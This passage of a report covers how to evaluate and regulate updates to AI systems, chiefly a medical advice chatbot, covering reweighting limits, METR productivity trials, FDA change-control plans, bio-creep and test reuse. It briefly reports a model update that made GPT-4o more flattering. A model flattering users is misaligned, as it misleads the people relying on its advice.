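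Engineers have the same problem when they train a language model on replies from an earlier version. *VESPO* (2026) states that the variance of whole-reply weights grows exponentially with length, which makes simple reweighting impractical. Weighting each token separately is less noisy, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that it gives a biased estimate, because it ignores differences in how likely the two versions are to produce the text before the token. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the weights on competition mathematics problems, comparing a model's first attempts with its attempts after feedback. The logarithm of the weight averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, which corresponds to a weight of more than 10⁶¹.

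In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried reweighting on replies to 4,961 prompts written by members of the public. The original replies came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

| Version whose quality they tried to infer | Effective sample size, as a share of the replies |
|---|---|
| Same model and system prompt, run again | 26.2% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% |
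| A larger Llama model | 0.7% |

The first figure should have been close to 100%, since nothing had changed. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the probabilities were unreliable, perhaps because of nondeterminism in the API. For a new system prompt, the 4,961 replies had an effective sample size of about 30. A statistical method for reducing extreme weights raised the effective sample size above 80% of the actual number of replies, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Weighting could not solve the underlying problem, which was that the old model had rarely written the kinds of replies that the new versions typically write.

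Generating new replies with each version and scoring them worked much better, putting 94% of pairs in the right order. The scores came from other language models, though. A developer can generate new replies for a few cents, but no patient has read them, so the scores are only a surrogate outcome.

Grouping replies by meaning makes reweighting more practical. If the output is one of five levels of care, researchers need only the probability of each level, which they can estimate by running both versions many times on each stored opening message. This requires either access to the old snapshot or repeated replies saved before the supplier withdrew it.

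### Programmers who no longer want to work without AI

Two trials with dated models show how hard it is to apply a result to later models. METR's first trial of AI in programming, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), covered 246 tasks by 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

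METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. However, if these are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, both results are a little over two standard errors below the first trial's. That is some evidence that the effect changed within a year, but not strong evidence, because the ten who returned may differ from the six who did not, and the new developers worked on more varied projects.

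METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, mainly because a control condition without AI had become hard to maintain. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Many participants also held back tasks they wanted to use AI for, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

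If developers keep some tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss a large part of AI's benefit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average saving of 35%. If developers withhold half of the tasks with the 60% saving, the trial will find an average saving of about 27%. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

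The remedies have drawbacks too. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also randomise developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from picking tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

The 19% figure is still good evidence about experienced developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and it shows that impressive benchmark results did not guarantee faster work. But it gives no usable estimate for current tools. A coding agent that completes a task by itself produces outputs that Cursor users never saw in early 2025, so Chen and Oberst's limits would cover the full range of possible outcomes.

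### Novices in a laboratory

The eight-week biology trial mentioned earlier is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a set of practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the language model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.759).

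With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. To have 80% power, the trial would have needed a true success rate of about 20% with a model, three times the rate without one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion rates limited the trial's power. The result is therefore evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models for novices on this sequence of tasks, but it provides little evidence about a smaller benefit and sets no upper limit on the benefit from later models.

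### Why null results usually age faster

If newer versions are at least as helpful as the ones they replace, a positive trial sets a minimum for the effect of later versions. If the old chatbot improved people's choices by between 1 and 9 percentage points, the new one should improve them by at least 1. A null result with an interval from −4 to 6 sets the minimum at −4, which doesn't rule out a benefit of any size. By the same reasoning, the slowdown METR found is a poor guide to the effect of current tools, since a newer tool could easily speed work up.

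The difference matters most when the concern is that a model might help people do something dangerous. A null result is reassuring in that case, but only until a more capable model comes out. A positive result would still be a warning about later models, unless their developers had added effective safeguards.

A newer version can be less helpful than the one it replaced. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering, and a new safety filter can block questions that an older version answered. A positive result can also become outdated when the chatbot hasn't changed, because the search engines used by the control group may have improved.

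Some null results remain valid for longer because the obstacle was not the model's ability. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, most of the failures arose in conversation with users. Researchers can check whether such an obstacle remains by giving a new version the opening messages from the old trial. If its replies now include questions about the symptoms that people left out, one reason for the null result may no longer apply, and a new trial is worth running.

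## Rules for approving changes to an authorised system

If the product is a medical device, the regulator must have accepted either the change or a procedure for making it before the developer installs a new version. This applies even if old trial data or new tests have convinced the developer that the new version is safe to install.

### Ordinary change control

Manufacturers of medical software often change their products to fix bugs or support new phones. In the US they must assess the effect of each change, test it, approve it and record it. They must also determine whether it alters the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If so, they generally have to send FDA a new marketing submission and wait for a decision. The threshold for a new submission is lower for the highest-risk devices, and their manufacturers report minor changes to FDA periodically.

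Under these rules, the maker of the advice chatbot would only need to file the paperwork to correct a misspelt button label, but replacing the model would almost certainly require a new submission. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a product that adopted all of them would have needed five new submissions.

The rules are also written for changes that someone decides to make. Lenz points out that a design change triggers retesting after release, but a generative product's performance may drift without one.

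### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get permission for future changes when FDA authorises the device. If a change follows the authorised plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission. FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, and in December 2022 Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025 to replace a December 2024 version. The guidance mainly covers the contents of a plan, FDA's review of it, labelling, and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

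The 2024 version describes three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. It also states how often updates will occur, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every site will get the same ones.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
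- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

FDA recommends that a plan list a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A device changed in breach of its plan is generally illegal to sell. In one of FDA's invented examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, which its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The company therefore needs a new submission.

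*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under a PCCP. IMVARIA's Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, a net gain of three correct diagnoses among the 83 patients with the disease and three among the 217 without it.

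These gains could easily be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. Version 2 had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and it could be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, well within the margin. But the margin was generous, because version 1's sensitivity was 41%, and a 10-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it had found.

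### A plan for the advice chatbot

Suppose FDA has authorised the advice chatbot, running on one named model snapshot, to tell adults which level of care to seek. The table shows how its developer might sort possible changes. The guidance's six worked examples all concern software for images, body signals or ventilator settings, so the judgements in the table apply FDA's general advice.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Reason or test |
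|---|---|---|
| Yearly update of the national guidelines it consults | Probably | Test the cases whose correct answer has changed, and a sample of the others |
| Shorter system prompt | Probably | Run every test case several times |
| A named newer snapshot from the same supplier | Possibly | Run the same cases, and have people hold conversations with it |
| Whatever model the supplier releases next | Unlikely | Nobody can describe the change in advance |
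| Continuous learning from users' ratings | Doubtful | The developer would have to limit how far the advice could move |
| Advice about children | No | The authorisation covers adults only |
| Prescribing antibiotics | No | This is a new intended use |

The tests don't cover everything that affects patients, so knowing what has changed helps the developer decide what else to test. If the tests did cover everything, a developer could reasonably object to the fourth judgement on the grounds that any model that passes is good enough, however it is named or described.

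The protocol would also need a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that still counts as "not worse". If both versions answer the same cases, the number of cases needed is about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² d/m²

where m is the margin and d is the share of cases that only one of the two versions gets right. With a margin of 2 points and d at 10%, this gives 1,960 cases. An equally good new version then has an 80% chance of passing, and one that is 2 points worse has a 2.5% chance. A 5-point margin would need only 314 cases, which is a strong temptation to choose one.

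Emergencies need a separate rule, because a small drop in average performance could consist entirely of missed heart attacks. Suppose the protocol requires the chatbot to recognise all of 300 new emergency cases. A version that misses 1% of emergencies would pass only about 5% of the time. But a version that misses 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time, so the developer would sometimes have to reject a good update.

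### Biological drugs and influenza vaccines

Regulators already let manufacturers change some medicines without repeating the clinical trials. Biological drugs, such as antibodies, come from living cells, and a new purification step can alter the molecule slightly. Under ICH's Q5E guideline, adopted in 2004, the manufacturer compares properties such as structure, purity and biological activity before and after the change. The two versions must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and existing knowledge must give good reason to think that any differences won't harm safety or efficacy. If laboratory tests can't settle this, the manufacturer may have to run animal or clinical studies.

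The method works because most of the process stays the same and the laboratory tests measure properties that determine what the drug does in the body. It can still fail. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a drug for anaemia, replaced a stabilising ingredient, and over the next few years some patients developed antibodies that stopped them from making red blood cells. Researchers still disagree about the exact cause.

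Manufacturers of influenza vaccines replace one or more virus strains in most years without running a new efficacy trial each time. They keep the manufacturing process the same and measure the dose of haemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the virus. Antibodies against this protein are associated with protection, but only loosely, since the circulating virus may differ from the one in the vaccine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated effectiveness from 10% in the 2004–05 season to 60% in 2010–11. The approval process ensures a consistent product, and researchers measure how well it protected people each season.

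Generative systems mostly lack such a link between a laboratory measure and the effect on people. The link is fairly short for software whose output leads straight to a referral, such as the retinopathy system. The advice chatbot has no equivalent of a haemagglutinin dose. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models scored highly when tested alone, but the people who used them did not.

Some changes need no such link. If a developer moves the same model to new processors and the distribution of replies stays the same, their effect on patients should stay the same too, whatever that effect is. The two-sample tests described earlier can check whether the distribution has changed, at least for the messages in the test. Comparability is therefore a good template for changes that are meant to keep the output the same. It gives little support for a new model that writes different replies, because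 the developer would have to know how those differences affect patients.

### How acceptable updates add up to a worse product

A non-inferiority margin allows a small loss with each update, and these losses can add up. Suppose the advice chatbot chooses the right level of care in 85% of cases, and each update may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the version before it. After ten updates, accuracy could be as low as 65%, even though every update met the standard. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

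A loss of 20 points is the worst case, and a version that is 2 points worse would rarely pass the 1,960-case test. But a version that is 1 point worse has about a 29% chance of passing. If a developer submitted a version every month, each 1 point worse than the one in use, three or four would be approved a year and the system would lose about 10 points in three years.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, note that a company may be trying to make its software simpler or cheaper, or may repeatedly overfit its training data. They simulated a diagnostic classifier and a developer who keeps proposing new versions. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved.

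In one simulation, the proposals alternated between giving up 2.5 points of sensitivity for 1.25 points of specificity and giving up 2.5 points of specificity for 1.25 points of sensitivity. Two in succession leave the product worse on both measures, even though each looks like a fair trade. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the final sensitivity in each simulation, averaged over 50 runs.

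| Approval policy | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the latest version allowed sensitivity to fall by about 7 points over roughly nine approved updates, and specificity fell by a similar amount. Comparing updates with the original version prevented most of that decline but worked badly in the second simulation. Once the product had improved, an update could be much worse than the current version and still be approved because it outperformed the original.

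The policy of comparing each new version with every approved version did well in both. A new version has to pass against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and so on. The policy also makes each test stricter to limit the expected number of bad approvals, in this case to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. However, it slows progress. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over 20 rounds was 75.3% under this policy, 77.1% when the comparison was only with the latest version, and 79.0% when every proposal was approved without testing.

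These results depend on patients and data staying much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models change over time, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, which matters for a chatbot whose users gradually change how they write. The simulations also cover only software that regulators judge on predictive accuracy, not on patients' outcomes. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

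FDA's practice offers some protection against bio-creep. In the guidance's example of patient-monitoring software, the company may reduce false alarms only if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. Fibresolve's plan also used the original device as the reference. Similarly, when a competitor seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one with a PCCP, the law requires a comparison with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. However, an updated version can become the reference once FDA has cleared it in a later submission, so the standard can still shift.

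### Reusing the test cases

If a developer tests successive updates on the same cases, the scores gradually become less trustworthy, because each result reveals something about the cases and the developer may adapt the next version to them, even unintentionally. Using new cases for each update solves this but takes a lot of doctors' time. If three doctors each spend five minutes per case on 1,960 cases, one test takes 490 hours of their time, and ten updates take 4,900 hours.

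*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several co-authors at FDA, examines a compromise in which the developer learns only whether each update passed. This limits how much information about the test data can leak. With ten updates, there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, different tests the developer might run, depending on which updates pass. A simple correction divides the 2.5% error rate among all of them. For the advice chatbot, this raises the number of cases needed from 1,960 to about 6,000, still far fewer than the 19,600 needed for ten separate test sets.

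The simple correction is wasteful because most of those 1,023 tests never take place. Feng and colleagues therefore pass an approved update's share of the error rate on to later tests. A developer who expects every update to pass can put the whole 2.5% on the first test and carry it forward after each success, so 1,960 cases are still enough. But the first failure uses up the 2.5%, and the developer then has to start again with new cases.

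Keeping the results secret also creates a safety risk. If the chatbot misses an emergency, its developer needs to see the case to fix the fault. One solution is to release failed emergency cases to the developer and replace them with new ones.

New test cases also make it harder to guard against bio-creep by comparing each new version with the original. The developer has to run the original on the new cases, and the supplier may have withdrawn that snapshot. Stored replies from the original cover only the old cases. The developer could instead require a fixed score, such as 83%, but the new cases may be easier or harder than the old ones. The best protection is to write a large reserve of cases before authorisation, run the original version on all of them while it is available, and save most of them for later updates.

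### Changes made by the model's supplier

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) works when the manufacturer controls the change. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee, observed that generative devices often rely on models that are meant to change quickly, and that another company usually develops these models. They are not generally intended to be medical devices. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, adds that a supplier's update can change how a regulated product behaves even when the product's own code stays the same.

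If the supplier of the advice chatbot's model makes such an update without telling the manufacturer, the manufacturer cannot follow its protocol, because patients are using the new version before anyone has tested it. The manufacturer is still responsible for the device.

In its 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to these updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes now. A useful contract for the advice chatbot would cover routing, safety filters and numerical precision as well as the model's weights, since all of these can alter the replies. It would also require the supplier to keep the old version available while the manufacturer tests the new one. Six doctors working full time would need about two weeks just to judge 1,960 new cases, so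 a month's notice would be tight. The contract should also forbid the supplier from training on the test cases, which the supplier receives whenever the manufacturer runs them.

No contract would have produced a warning of the faults that affected Claude in 2025, because Anthropic did not plan them. The manufacturer still has to retest regularly, using the monitoring methods described earlier, and needs something to switch to if a test fails. One question in FDA's guidance is whether a plan includes criteria for returning to an earlier version. Fibresolve's maker can return to version 1 because it owns it, but the maker of the advice chatbot might have to suspend the service and send people to a telephone line.

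The paper also proposes a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would give FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to with permission. According to Innolitics, it could include:

- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data
- known failures in healthcare and test results for different groups of patients
- safeguards, access to audit logs and commitments to give notice of updates

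Master files already exist for other device components, and in 2024 FDA suggested one to Innolitics for a model inside another company's product. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

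FDA itself raises the main objection, that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are probably a small part of their business, and a promise to announce changes would restrict how they run the rest. Confidentiality protects their trade secrets but doesn't remove that restriction. Innolitics thinks a file could help a supplier stand out from its competitors. That seems most likely for suppliers that want hospitals as customers. FDA could strengthen the incentive by accepting a good file in place of some of the device maker's paperwork.

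The notice commitments would be the most valuable part of a file because they would let a device maker retest a new version of the model before patients use it. The maker would have to retest even if it knew the model's architecture, since it cannot determine from the architecture whether the new version still sends people with chest pain to hospital.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. A provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be, and that its idea of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in EU law on medical devices. The US guidance is much more specific.

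The exception will also have no practical effect on medical devices for some time. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that Regulation 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postpones the Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that the matching duties under the Act can be limited.

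Under device law, a significant change to a device can require a new assessment, and Freyer and colleagues say that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell software that never changes. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the Medical Device Regulation. By late August 2026 the European Parliament's health committee had produced a draft report, but the proposal was still in the legislative process.

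Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but expect it to help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee. It would not cover a system that keeps learning from new data, or an agent that searches a medical database whose contents change. They note that in the US, the flexibility of a plan depends on what the regulator will accept. Until the reform becomes law, a manufacturer that wants to move an authorised chatbot to a new model in the EU may need a new assessment, usually by a notified body (an independent organisation that checks medical devices).
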